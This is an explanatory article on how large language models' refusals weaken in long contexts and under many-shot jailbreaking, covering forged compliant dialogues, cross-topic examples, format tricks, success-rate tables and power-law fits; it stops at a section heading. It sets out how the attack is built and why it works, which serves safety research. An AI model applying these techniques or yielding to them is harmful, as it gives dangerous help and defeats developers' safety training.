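# Degradation of Safety Behavior in Long Contexts and Many-Shot Prompting

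## Background: refusals, in-context learning and how failures are measured

Large language models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The companies that offer them as assistants train them to decline harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to build a weapon. That training holds less reliably when the model must process a lot of text before answering, especially text with many examples of an assistant going along with harmful requests. The best-known deliberate use of this weakness is many-shot jailbreaking, in which someone fills a prompt with dozens or hundreds of invented dialogues where an assistant complies, then adds a real harmful request at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) showed that this worked on models from several companies. Refusals can also weaken without invented dialogues. *LongSafety* (2025), a benchmark of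 requests paired with long texts, reports that models answered safely less often in long contexts than in short ones.

### Tokens and context windows

A model reads text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. As a rule of thumb, according to OpenAI's help pages, a token of English text is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so 100 tokens are about 75 words. The number of tokens varies with the language and the model.

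The context is all the text a model reads before it answers. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results. The context window is the maximum combined size of the context and the model's answer. OpenAI's specification page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. At about 0.75 words per token, that input limit is nearly 700,000 words.

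At the start of 2023, context windows held around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language account of the research by Anil and colleagues. By April 2024 some models took a million tokens or more. A million is now the usual size for the strongest models. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives that figure for seven models in the company's chat product, and 500,000 or 200,000 for older ones. Google's Gemini 4 Neon also has a million-token window, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. A few models have larger windows. Dotson's *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents* (December 2026) reports on a start-up's model with a window of four million tokens.

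The start-up's chief executive told Dotson that its business customers typically keep to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. He sells longer windows, so he has a reason to emphasize this. A conversation, however, fills the window as it continues, because every message and answer stays in the context, as Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* explains. The hundredth question therefore reaches the model along with the ninety-nine earlier exchanges. Near the limit, Anthropic's apps summarize older messages to make room, after which the model works partly from a summary instead of the words the user typed.

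The length of a "long" context also varies widely between experiments. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) used a window of 8,192 tokens. Anil and colleagues tested up to nearly 70,000 tokens, and *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 128,000. These are all far short of a million tokens, so applying the results to today's largest contexts requires extrapolation.

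### What post-training teaches, and on what

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text but has no consistent way of responding to requests. Developers then apply post-training, which has two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the answers in sample conversations, including some refusals. In reinforcement learning, a separate preference model scores the model's own answers, and training reinforces those that score well. Answers that help with something harmful score badly.

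Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, but the model most likely keeps the knowledge needed to answer them. Developers can build what Anil and colleagues call a "helpful-only" model, which is tuned to follow instructions but has had no harmlessness training, and it will answer questions that the safety-trained version declines. Post-training changes the probability that a model gives such an answer, and a change in context can shift that probability again.

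Post-training also teaches the model to treat text differently according to its role. Special markers divide a chat model's context into system, user and assistant text, and often tool results. Ackerman and Panickssery describe what a model learns about each role. System text is authoritative, since system prompts in the training data never ask for anything bad and the model always follows them. User and tool text comes from outside and may contain anything, including rude words, errors and harmful requests. Assistant text is the part that training optimizes, and it nearly always shows an assistant that is helpful and follows the rules.

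A language model's only record of its earlier answers is the assistant text in its context. A program that calls the model through its API can supply assistant text that the model never wrote, though consumer apps such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not allow this when Anil and colleagues tested the attack. An API caller can therefore fill the context with assistant turns that comply with harmful requests, a situation that post-training gave the model very little practice with.

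Safety training included few long contexts of any kind. *LongSafety* (2024), a paper on safety training for long-context models (not the 2025 benchmark of the same name), reports that earlier safety research focused on short contexts and neglected long ones. Part of the reason is surely that models with longer contexts weren't available. Llama 2 70B, Meta's open model of 2023, accepted at most 4,096 tokens, which limited how many examples Anil and colleagues could try on it. Even when they tried to train models to resist the attack, they used short prompts with up to ten invented dialogues, while attacks elsewhere in their paper used up to 256. They conclude that the ordinary mix of supervised and reinforcement learning is enough against the short version of the attack but fails when the context is long.

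### In-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, if a prompt lists "bread, pain", then "water, eau", then "dog, chien", and ends on "house", the model will very probably continue with "maison", even without an instruction to translate. Researchers call each example a shot, and describe prompts as few-shot or many-shot.

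In-context learning also works for patterns that look nothing like ordinary text. Ackerman and Panickssery used a task where each example was a row of sixteen ones and zeros followed by a row of sixteen "evens" and "odds". The prompt contained no instructions, so the model had to work out the rule from the examples. In their preliminary tests, it did better with more examples, up to a point. Developers want to keep this ability because it lets users show a model what they need when describing it would be awkward. But examples can demonstrate a pattern of agreeing to every request as easily as they can demonstrate French.

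### Refusal rate and attack success rate

The simplest measure of safety is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. It should be measured on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones but be useless. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore counted refusals on 200 prompts that a model ought to refuse and 200 harmless ones that look alarming.

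The refusal rate on harmful requests can fall without the model giving more dangerous help. In a long context, the model may instead lose track of the request and ramble, or answer some other question in the prompt. If only the refusal rate is measured, these failures of competence look the same as failures of safety.

The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, is meant to be stricter than the refusal rate. Thousands of answers are too many to read by hand, so a judge, usually another language model, scores them. How strict the measure is depends on the judge. Anil and colleagues used a classifier that detects refusals, so their success rate is close to 100% minus the refusal rate. Ackerman and Panickssery had two commercial models judge whether each answer was appropriate. They also asked these models which was better, the original model's answer or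 the retrained model's, and ran each pair twice with the order swapped, presumably because a judge may favor whichever answer comes first.

Their judges read only the final question and the answer. When the harm depends on a long document, a judge has to read the document too, and may then have the same weakness that is being studied. The 2025 *LongSafety* checked its automatic judges against human labels. Three crowd workers labeled each test case as safe or unsafe, and the final check set had 500 cases, half of each kind. Such a check helps show how far to trust a judge on similar material, but it would not reveal whether the judge gets worse at ten times the length.

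Even a perfect judge can only score the answers a model produces. Ackerman and Panickssery generated answers by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer per prompt. A harmful answer that ordinary random sampling would produce one time in five may never appear this way. Random sampling can also miss harmful answers, since one with a probability of one in ten thousand will almost certainly not appear in a test of a hundred answers. The measured success rate would then be zero, and would probably still be zero if that probability rose tenfold.

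### Negative log-likelihood

Researchers get around this by leaving out the sampling. They fix a harmful answer in advance and compute the probability that the model gives to exactly that answer. The usual form is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability. With n examples in the prompt, the definition that Anil and colleagues use is

NLL = E[ −log P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*) ]

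Here q* is the final request, a* is the fixed harmful answer, and q₁, a₁ up to qₙ, aₙ are the example questions and their answers. E is an average over many random choices of examples and final requests. For a harmful answer, a higher NLL is safer.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, each conditional on the tokens before it. The whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.605, so the NLL is 4.605. Adding the NLLs of the individual tokens gives the same result, 0.693 + 2.303 + 1.609 = 4.605. Each tenfold rise in probability lowers the NLL by 2.303, whatever the starting probability.

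| Probability of the harmful answer | NLL | Chance of seeing it at least once in 100 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.51 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.21 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.61 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.30 | over 99.9% |

From the top row to the third, the answer becomes a hundred times more likely and the NLL drops from 11.51 to 6.91, but a tester who samples 100 answers will still probably not see it. Anil and colleagues chose log-probabilities for this reason, and the resulting curves were smooth enough to show that risk follows a power law in the number of examples.

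The drawback is that an NLL measures the probability of only one particular wording. In Anil and colleagues' insult experiments, the model is asked harmless questions and the bad behavior is insulting the user. The NLL is around 100, which means the chosen insult has a probability of less than one in 10⁴³. Yet with enough examples the model insulted users nearly every time, because there are countless other ways to do it. The NLL translates directly into how often the behavior occurs only when the answer is a single word, as in the same paper's yes-or-no personality questions. Ackerman and Panickssery divide the NLL by the number of tokens, which at least makes long and short answers comparable. On one of their datasets, they estimate by rough interpolation that harmful answers from one small model began to appear at an NLL of around 1.0 per token.

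Training can also change the NLL for reasons that have little to do with safety. Anil and colleagues found that the NLL of their harmless reference answers rose too after reinforcement learning, probably because the model's style had drifted away from that of the answers. The same drift could account for some of the rise in the NLL of a harmful answer, so it is worth examining sampled answers as well. Measuring NLL also requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every company provides. The paper's cross-company comparison omits Google DeepMind's models for this reason.

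### Three explanations, and a dispute about training

Researchers have three explanations for why refusals weaken, and all of them could be partly right. Anil and colleagues attribute many-shot jailbreaking to in-context learning, in which the examples teach the model to comply much as word pairs teach it to translate. Kim and colleagues attribute it to length. In their experiments, context length was the main factor in whether an attack worked, and even random filler text could get past a model's safety training. The third explanation is that models get worse at everything as the context grows. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as tokens accumulate, which is known as context rot, and a model that recalls a document less reliably might also refuse less reliably. Researchers also still disagree about whether training can fix the problem. Anil and colleagues found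 that training against the attack only raised the number of examples the attack needed to succeed. Ackerman and Panickssery report that their fine-tuning greatly reduced the effect of each further example, and on some datasets removed it, though they tested a single model of 8 billion parameters with at most 48 examples.

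## The case that examples in the prompt override safety training

The first explanation is that a jailbreak is an ordinary case of in-context learning, and that enough examples of compliance in the prompt outweigh the model's post-training.

### Few-shot attacks in 2023

The idea is older than long context windows. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) sorts known jailbreaks (inputs that make a model depart from what its developers intended) into types, including "few-shot hacking", in which the attacker's input contains several deliberately misleading examples. In the paper's illustration, which involves no dangerous knowledge, a model has the job of labeling sentences as positive or negative, and the user supplies a few examples with the labels swapped. The examples change the meaning of the task, and the model performs the changed task.

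Later that year, Wei, Wang and Wang (2023) used the same idea to overcome refusals in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. They put a few harmful requests, each with a full harmful answer, before the request they wanted answered. Without these examples, Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, refused all 100 harmful requests they tested. The attack success rate rose to 10% with one example, 18% with three and 44% with five. They picked the five example requests at random and used the same five for every target. Strings of optimized gibberish succeeded 98% or 99% of the time on this model, but a filter that rejects improbable text blocked all of them and none of the example dialogues, which read like normal language.

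In a side experiment in the same paper, the researchers cut each harmful answer down to a single agreeable opening sentence to fit more examples into the prompt. The model then wrote a similar opening sentence and stopped, copying even the length of the examples. If the examples had simply switched off its safety training, one would expect it to go on and answer the question. When the researchers used examples of refusals instead, models became harder to jailbreak by other methods.

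A later version of the paper went up to twenty examples and added GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Answers were scored by both a judge model and a search for refusal phrases, and a person settled disagreements. The attack's success rate on GPT-4 was 1% with five examples, 46% with ten and 81% with twenty. On a second benchmark, drawn from a different source than the examples, GPT-4's rate rose from 11% without examples to 65% with twenty. Llama 2's chat model reached 58% with ten examples, which filled its context window.

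### The many-shot experiments

By 2024, context windows could hold hundreds of examples, and Anil and colleagues tested their effect on models. They had a helpful-only model write the answers, shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a long dialogue between a user and an assistant, and added the real request at the end. They varied the number of pairs, up to 256, in three settings.

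The first setting, malicious use, consisted of requests that would break the usage policies of the large AI companies. They fell into four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. A model wrote about 2,500 questions per category, and the researchers read 200 from each to confirm that a direct answer would be harmful. Claude 2.0 was the model under attack and, in a separate short prompt, also judged the answers. Its judgments matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers.

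In the second setting, the model answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and the harmful answer was the one that showed the trait. The third setting used 568 harmless, human-written questions on subjects like cooking or buying a guitar. The assistant in the planted dialogues answered such questions with insults, to test whether the real model would start doing the same.

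Anil and colleagues sum up the results on Claude 2.0 by saying that the attack did not work at all with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. Their detailed figures for malicious use, which stop at 205 examples, are less tidy:

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
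| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The summary fits the results at the lower end. A handful of examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, so tests using only short prompts would have made the model look safe. "Consistently" overstates the results at the upper end, since Claude 2.0 still declined most of the violent requests with 205 examples.

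The researchers also report that the success rate showed no plateau, even in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. Between 128 and 205 examples, it rose by 10 to 21 points in three of the categories but by only 3 in discrimination. All the percentages are multiples of 1/256, so each one is probably based on 256 answers, which would give a margin of error of about six points either way for rates near 50%. The paper has no error bars. The success rate for discrimination may have started to level off, or the small rise may be noise.

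Claude 2.0 needed far fewer examples to insult users than to comply with malicious requests. With about 8 examples, it insulted the user more than half the time, and with 256, more than 90% of the time. The finding that 5 examples had no effect therefore fits the malicious requests better than the insults.

The insult test is good evidence for the first explanation. The user's question is harmless, so there is no harmful request for the model to overlook, and eight short exchanges are not a long context. A model that was merely getting worse at everything might give vague or wrong answers about guitars, but it's hard to see why it would become abusive unless it was following the examples.

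Anil and colleagues compared models from different companies only on the personality questions. They report that around 128 examples were enough for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all to adopt the harmful behavior. With enough examples, the rate of psychopathic answers came close to 100% on all five models, though a one-word answer is probably much easier to shift than a refusal to write a page of instructions. The many-shot figures for malicious requests come from Claude 2.0 alone. Wei and colleagues add results for GPT-4, with up to twenty examples.

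Anil and colleagues had further reason to call this in-context learning because the curves had the same mathematical form as those from models learning harmless tasks from examples. Larger models, which tend to be better at in-context learning, also often needed fewer examples to fail.

### When the examples are about something else

Someone who wants instructions for a weapon usually has no sample answers about weapons to put in the prompt. If the attack needed examples on the same topic, it would mostly give people information they already had. Anil and colleagues therefore tested what happens when none of the examples cover the topic of the final request.

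The final requests came from the deception category. The attack failed when all the examples came from discrimination, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked as well as it did with examples of deception itself. The researchers then repeated the test with each of the four categories as the target, using examples from the other three. In most categories, the success rate was lower than with matching examples but still rose steadily as the number of examples grew, so the full recovery seen for deception was the attack's best case.

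The contrast may arise because the model picks up whatever the examples have in common. Examples drawn only from discrimination share a topic, so the model can take them as a pattern about that topic. Varied examples share little except that the assistant always complies, so compliance carries over to the new request. The researchers conclude only that diversity matters, and they suggest that a sufficiently long and varied prompt might work as a "universal" jailbreak for any request.

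The failed version of the attack also helps separate the effect of the examples from the effect of prompt length. The main experiments can't do this because more examples always meant a longer prompt. The discrimination-only prompts were full of harmful dialogues and presumably about as long as the varied prompts with the same number of examples, but they did not work. At these lengths, then, neither the number of tokens nor the mere presence of harmful text was enough to break the refusals. This is only one comparison, and the researchers did not design it as a control for length, but it is the closest thing to one in the paper.

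Even varied examples cannot give a model knowledge it lacks, though they can make it willing to answer. This limit matters for the most dangerous requests.

### A second test on HarmBench

A separate group within the same team repeated the work with its own code, on Claude 2.0 through Anthropic's public API. The group used a 200-request version of HarmBench, a public benchmark that scores many attack methods against the same set of harmful requests. The requests covered subjects from cybercrime to misinformation. The group collected its example dialogues from answers that 18 models had given under earlier attacks, which HarmBench's creators had published.

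With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. The best earlier method that HarmBench had tried on Claude 2.0 without access to the model's internals succeeded on 2%. Combining the planted dialogues with other jailbreaks raised the success rate to around 40%. Drawing the examples from the same category as the request also helped, mainly when there were few examples.

GPT-4 judged the answers in this test by a stricter standard than the refusal detector used in the main experiments. It counted an answer as a success only if the answer did the harmful thing or clearly tried to. Its verdicts matched HarmBench's own labels on 91% of 200,000 answers. Where they differed, the HarmBench label was "harmful" about three times in four, and after reading many of these cases the group mostly agreed with GPT-4. This addresses the concern that some of the "harmful" answers in the main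 results might just be rambling that was not a refusal. The 31% is near the bottom of the 29% to 65% range in the table above for 128 examples, about as expected with a stricter judge, although the requests were different too.

The same people at the same company ran the replication on the same model, and Anil and colleagues call it an unofficial attempt to replicate their own findings. Outsiders would have trouble repeating the main experiments exactly, because most of the code, data and models are proprietary.

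### Why a forged dialogue works

Forged answers can mislead a language model because its only record of its earlier answers is the assistant text in its context, where an answer typed in by an attacker has the same form as a real one. A person who read a forged transcript of their own past statements, by contrast, would say that they had never said those things.

According to the in-context learning account, who wrote the examples hardly matters. A model can learn from a list of English and French words that it didn't write. Likewise, after two hundred exchanges in which an assistant answers everything, the most likely continuation is another answer, even if the model wrote none of those exchanges.

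The model doesn't need the usual labels to distinguish the user from the assistant. In one experiment, researchers replaced those labels with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the model's internal representations of the new words came to resemble those of the real labels.

On this view, safety training still affects the model's response, but the examples in the prompt work against it, and each additional example increases their influence a little. This is why the same attack can seem harmless with 8 examples and succeed more than half the time with 205.

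### Newer models

All five models that Anil and colleagues attacked date from 2023, so the success rates above describe older models. Before the paper came out in April 2024, they briefed other AI developers, and Anthropic put some protections in place on its own systems. They published partly because the attack is so simple that others would probably find it soon anyway.

In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that many-shot attacks still worked on newer open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Success rates varied greatly from one model to the next, and the researchers attributed the attacks' success mainly to prompt length.

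The closest recent support for the in-context learning account comes from models that handle images as well as text. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), the attack success rate rose with the number of harmful examples on every model tested. It also rose with the share of examples that were harmful, so mixing in harmless ones weakened the attack. The paper interprets the harmless examples as counter-evidence that pulls the model back toward its normal behavior. Context length alone does not easily explain the weakening, since harmless examples also take up room in the context.

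Some tests of newer flagship models use too few examples to be informative. *Safety Paradox* (2026) includes many-shot prompts among its comparison attacks and tests models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but it uses only thirty examples per prompt. Even Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to just 4% to 18% of malicious requests at 32 examples, so a low rate at thirty would not show that a newer model can withstand three hundred.

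Many current models, unlike Claude 2.0, also reason at length before they answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted a variety of attacks better when given more computing time to reason. The attacks' success rate often fell toward zero, with important exceptions, even though the researchers had not trained the models against them. If this holds for planted dialogues, attackers should need more of them to override a reasoning model's safety training. But attackers also have room for more, now that million-token context windows are common.

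## How harmful compliance grows with the number of examples

The success rate of the attack on Claude 2.0 rose steadily between 8 and 205 examples. Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of fixed harmful answers fell as a power law in the number of examples on every task they tried. If the power law holds, a developer could test a model with a few dozen examples and calculate how many would make the attack succeed.

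### The power law, term by term

The law is

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

where n is the number of examples and C, α and K are constants that researchers fit to the measurements.

C sets the height of the curve. With one example, n^(−α) equals 1, so the NLL is C + K. A large C means the harmful answer starts out very unlikely.

α sets how quickly further examples help the attacker. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). If α is 0.5, that factor is about 0.71, so each doubling removes 29% of the term, whether from 4 examples to 8 or from 128 to 256. A single extra example therefore matters less and less as the prompt grows.

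As n increases, the first term shrinks toward zero and the NLL falls toward K, so the probability of the answer can never exceed e^(−K). If K is 0, enough examples make the answer almost certain, but if K is 2.3, its probability stays below about 10% however long the prompt is. A positive K is less reassuring when the answer is long, because the NLL covers only one of the many ways to word it.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

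log NLL = log C − α log n

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with slope −α and height C at n = 1, so researchers call C the intercept and α the slope. If K is positive, the curve bends away from the line and flattens out at K.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that the harmful answer is a single word, that C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and that the developer treats an NLL of 1 as dangerous. The number of examples that brings the NLL down to 1 is

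n = (C/1)^(1/α) = 8² = 64

| Examples | NLL | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Doubling C to 16 raises the number of examples needed from 64 to 256. Halving α to 0.25 instead raises it to 4,096. Raising K to 0.5 gives 256, and if K is 1 or more, no number of examples is enough. A higher C therefore only increases the number needed, though possibly beyond what fits in any prompt the model accepts. Anil and colleagues argue that a lasting fix would have to lower α or raise K, but the training they tried mostly raised C.

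### Prompts with no examples

The plain power law fails at n = 0. Zero raised to a negative power means dividing by zero, so the NLL would be infinite and the harmful answer impossible, but real models give every answer some probability. The curves of the five models in the cross-company comparison also became straight only after enough examples.

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues propose a bounded version:

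NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The new constant, n_c, is roughly the number of examples at which the curve starts to bend downward. With no examples, the NLL is C + K. When n is much larger than n_c, the 1 hardly matters and the formula is nearly a power law again. If n_c is 4 and the other invented numbers stay the same, the NLL is 8 with no examples, 4 with 12 and 1 with 252.

The bounded law closely fit four models' answers to the psychopathy questions, even with few examples. The models differed in size and came from a family older than Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues concede that the law may fit better simply because it has one more constant to adjust.

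### The same curve on harmless tasks

If many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning, harmless tasks should produce the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues checked this on six question sets, including TriviaQA (general knowledge), LogiQA (logical reasoning about a short passage) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). They used the pretrained version of Claude 2.0, before any post-training. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answers also followed a power law in the number of examples. Earlier research had found that a model's prediction error on ordinary text falls as a power law in the number of preceding tokens.

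Ackerman and Panickssery also found the power law in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using three sets of harmful dialogues. The pattern is therefore not limited to Anthropic's models or to one team's code.

The evidence for the power law is stronger for yes-or-no personality questions than for malicious requests, which matter most for safety. On the personality questions, the NLL fell by several powers of ten, and a straight line on logarithmic axes over such a range is unlikely to be a coincidence. For written answers to malicious requests, the NLL stayed between roughly 400 and 560, because it is a sum over every token of a long answer. Many smooth falling curves would look straight over a range that narrow.

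Many unrelated processes produce power laws, so a shared shape is only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism. Anil and colleagues claim only that the match gives "some evidence" of a connection.

### Changing the format

A developer might try to detect the attack by looking for the repeated labels that mark user and assistant turns. Anil and colleagues used the insult task to test how much the attack depends on these labels. They swapped the labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer".

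Changing the prompt format shifted the intercept substantially but hardly affected the slope. An attacker who has to avoid the normal labels can therefore still succeed with a long enough prompt. The altered formats seemed to work better than the normal one, possibly because post-training had never covered them.

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result on Llama 3.1 8B. They assumed the company hosting the model strips out the real labels, so the attacker has to invent substitutes. On three sets of harmful questions, the invented labels made the slope significantly flatter. On insults, the slope was the same with real and invented labels, as it was for Claude 2.0. On all four sets, the invented labels made harmful answers less likely at the longest prompts. The finding that format changes only the intercept may therefore be true of insults but not of harmful requests in general. Whether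 a new format helps or hurts the attacker also seems to depend on the model.

Adding a second jailbreak can also change the curve. When Anil and colleagues combined the planted dialogues with a method that pushes the model to begin its answer agreeably, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length they tested. Adding a string of optimized gibberish instead made harmful answers far more likely when there were no examples, but had much less effect in long prompts. The researchers suspect the string works only at certain positions in the text.

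### Larger models

Anil and colleagues also attacked Claude 2.0 family models of several sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning, and fitted a power law to each. Larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. In the invented example, even a small increase in the exponent α, from 0.5 to 0.6, halves the number of examples needed, from 64 to 32.

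Anil and colleagues infer that larger models may be more vulnerable to the attack. This is plausible, because the ability to learn from examples is part of what makes larger models more useful.

But another result in the same paper complicates this. On two harmless question sets, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), the best description was a "double scaling law":

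NLL = C₁ (1 + n/n_c)^(−α₁) + C₂ (1 + N/N_c)^(−α₂)

N is the number of model parameters, and the fit covered models of up to 52 billion parameters. The first term depends only on the number of examples and the second only on the model's size. A larger model therefore starts from a lower NLL and has a lower floor, but α₁ is the same at every size. The double law did not fit the psychopathy questions. Whether larger models learn faster from examples or are just better to begin with seems to vary with the task. Both sets of results come from one company's models of 2023 or earlier.

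### Why a power law might arise

Anil and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical account of how the power law could arise. It is based on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of these, called induction heads, help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it.

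The simplified model handles a prompt in three stages:

1. The early layers gather the information in each example onto that example's last token.
2. A single attention head in a middle layer attends equally to all those last tokens and writes their average onto a token in the final question.
3. The remaining layers combine this average with the question and produce an answer.

If vᵢ is the information from example i, the head's output is

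hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n

The average of a few examples can be far from the average of all possible examples, which Anil and colleagues call v. As the number of examples n grows, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The next step is to work out how much this error changes the chance of a harmful answer. A small error in one direction raises the chance and an equal error in the opposite direction lowers it, so to a first approximation errors cancel out over many prompts. What remains depends on the square of the error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The expected success rate after n examples is therefore roughly

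limit + c/n

where the limit is the success rate when the head's output is exactly v, and c is a constant. This is a power law with an exponent of 1. If the limiting probability is above zero, the NLL approaches its own limit at the same rate.

The same law could also come from the start marker at the beginning of a model's context. This marker contains nothing about the examples but still gets a little of the head's attention. As examples accumulate, its share of the attention falls roughly as 1/n, and so does its influence on the answer.

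Anil and colleagues left testing these mechanisms to future work. The account predicts the same exponent for every task, but other measurements found different exponents, which casts doubt on it. *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (2025) reports exponents for how quickly errors fell as examples were added. The exponent was about 0.98 for linear regression, close to the prediction, but 0.51 for a sparse version of the same problem and 0.43 for decision trees.

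The success rates on Claude 2.0 don't fit well either. With an exponent of 1, each doubling of the examples should add half as much to the success rate as the previous doubling. In the deception category, the rate rose by 14 points between 64 and 128 examples, then by 21 points between 128 and 205, even though that is less than a doubling. The calculation applies only when n is large, so 205 examples may be too few.

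Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reject the simplified model outright because it predicts a curve that levels off only as n grows, while curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. The derivation was never meant for small n, so this objection shows that the simplified model is incomplete more than that it is wrong.

### Other curves that fit

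Arora and colleagues also compared four curves on the same data: the power law, its bounded version, a logistic curve (S-shaped in the logarithm of n) and a Bayesian curve of their own. They derived the Bayesian curve by treating the model as a learner that updates the probability of each task it might be facing. They tested seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The prompts covered reasoning, personality questions and harmful requests, and filled windows of about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

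They measured each curve's typical error as a fraction of the average probability it was meant to predict. They also trained small models on artificial data, fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points, and measured how well it predicted the rest.

| Curve | Error when fitted to all the data, real models | Error when predicting from the first 5%, small models |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.168 | 0.062 |
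| Bounded power law | 0.164 | 0.114 |
| Logistic | 0.160 | 0.081 |
| Bayesian | 0.163 | 0.049 |

On real models, most of the differences between the curves were not statistically significant. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for any particular formula, including the power law.

The averages in the first column obscure how much larger the errors were on harmful requests. On the personality questions, errors for the Llama models were mostly below 0.05. On harmful requests, where the researchers measured the probability of an agreeable opening phrase, errors ranged from about 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.2 for Gemma 2B. An error of 1.2 means the typical miss was larger than the average probability. For some models, none of the four curves was a useful description of compliance with harmful requests.

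Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) also prefer an S-shaped curve in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They repeated the many-shot personality experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples, and tested two other models of similar size. The probability of answering in character rose slowly, then quickly around 50%, and then leveled off. They fitted this with an S-curve in n^(1−α), where α now measures how much the model discounts additional examples. The curve's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' actual probabilities.

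The two formulas conflict less than they seem to. If the NLL follows a power law, the probability also traces an S-shape when plotted against the logarithm of n, as the invented table above suggests. The formulas differ mainly once the harmful answer is very likely, where the S-curve makes the NLL fall faster than any power law would. Under either formula, developers can see a model look safe over a long stretch of the curve and then fail over a fairly short one.

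### How far the curve can be extended

The second column of the table matters more to a developer who wants to predict failures from short tests. The bounded law fitted complete curves slightly better than the plain one, but its predictions from the first 5% of the points were the worst of the four. Early points probably contain too little information to estimate an extra constant. When the researchers fitted the first 20% instead, all four curves predicted the rest about equally well. They ran this test only on small models trained on artificial data, so it's unclear how well any of the curves would predict a commercial model's behavior.

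Arora and colleagues also discarded the last 10% of each context window in their experiments on real models, because many of the models got worse near the limit. Their curves may therefore not apply to a prompt that fills the window.

Projections can quickly go beyond the tested range. After fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to resist the attack, for example, Ackerman and Panickssery extended its curve to estimate that it would start giving harmful answers again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They could not check this in the same set-up, because their longest test prompts had 48 examples and 32,000 tokens is four times the context window they used.

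The gap is wider for current models. In the malicious-use tests on Claude 2.0, 205 examples took nearly 70,000 tokens. A million-token window would hold almost 3,000 examples of that length. No measurement in these papers uses close to that many, and a small error in α or K would make a large difference at that count. In the invented example, the NLL after 3,000 examples is 0.15 if K is 0, which is a probability of 86%. If K is 1, which would be hard to detect from a few early points, the probability never gets above 37%.

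### What averages hide

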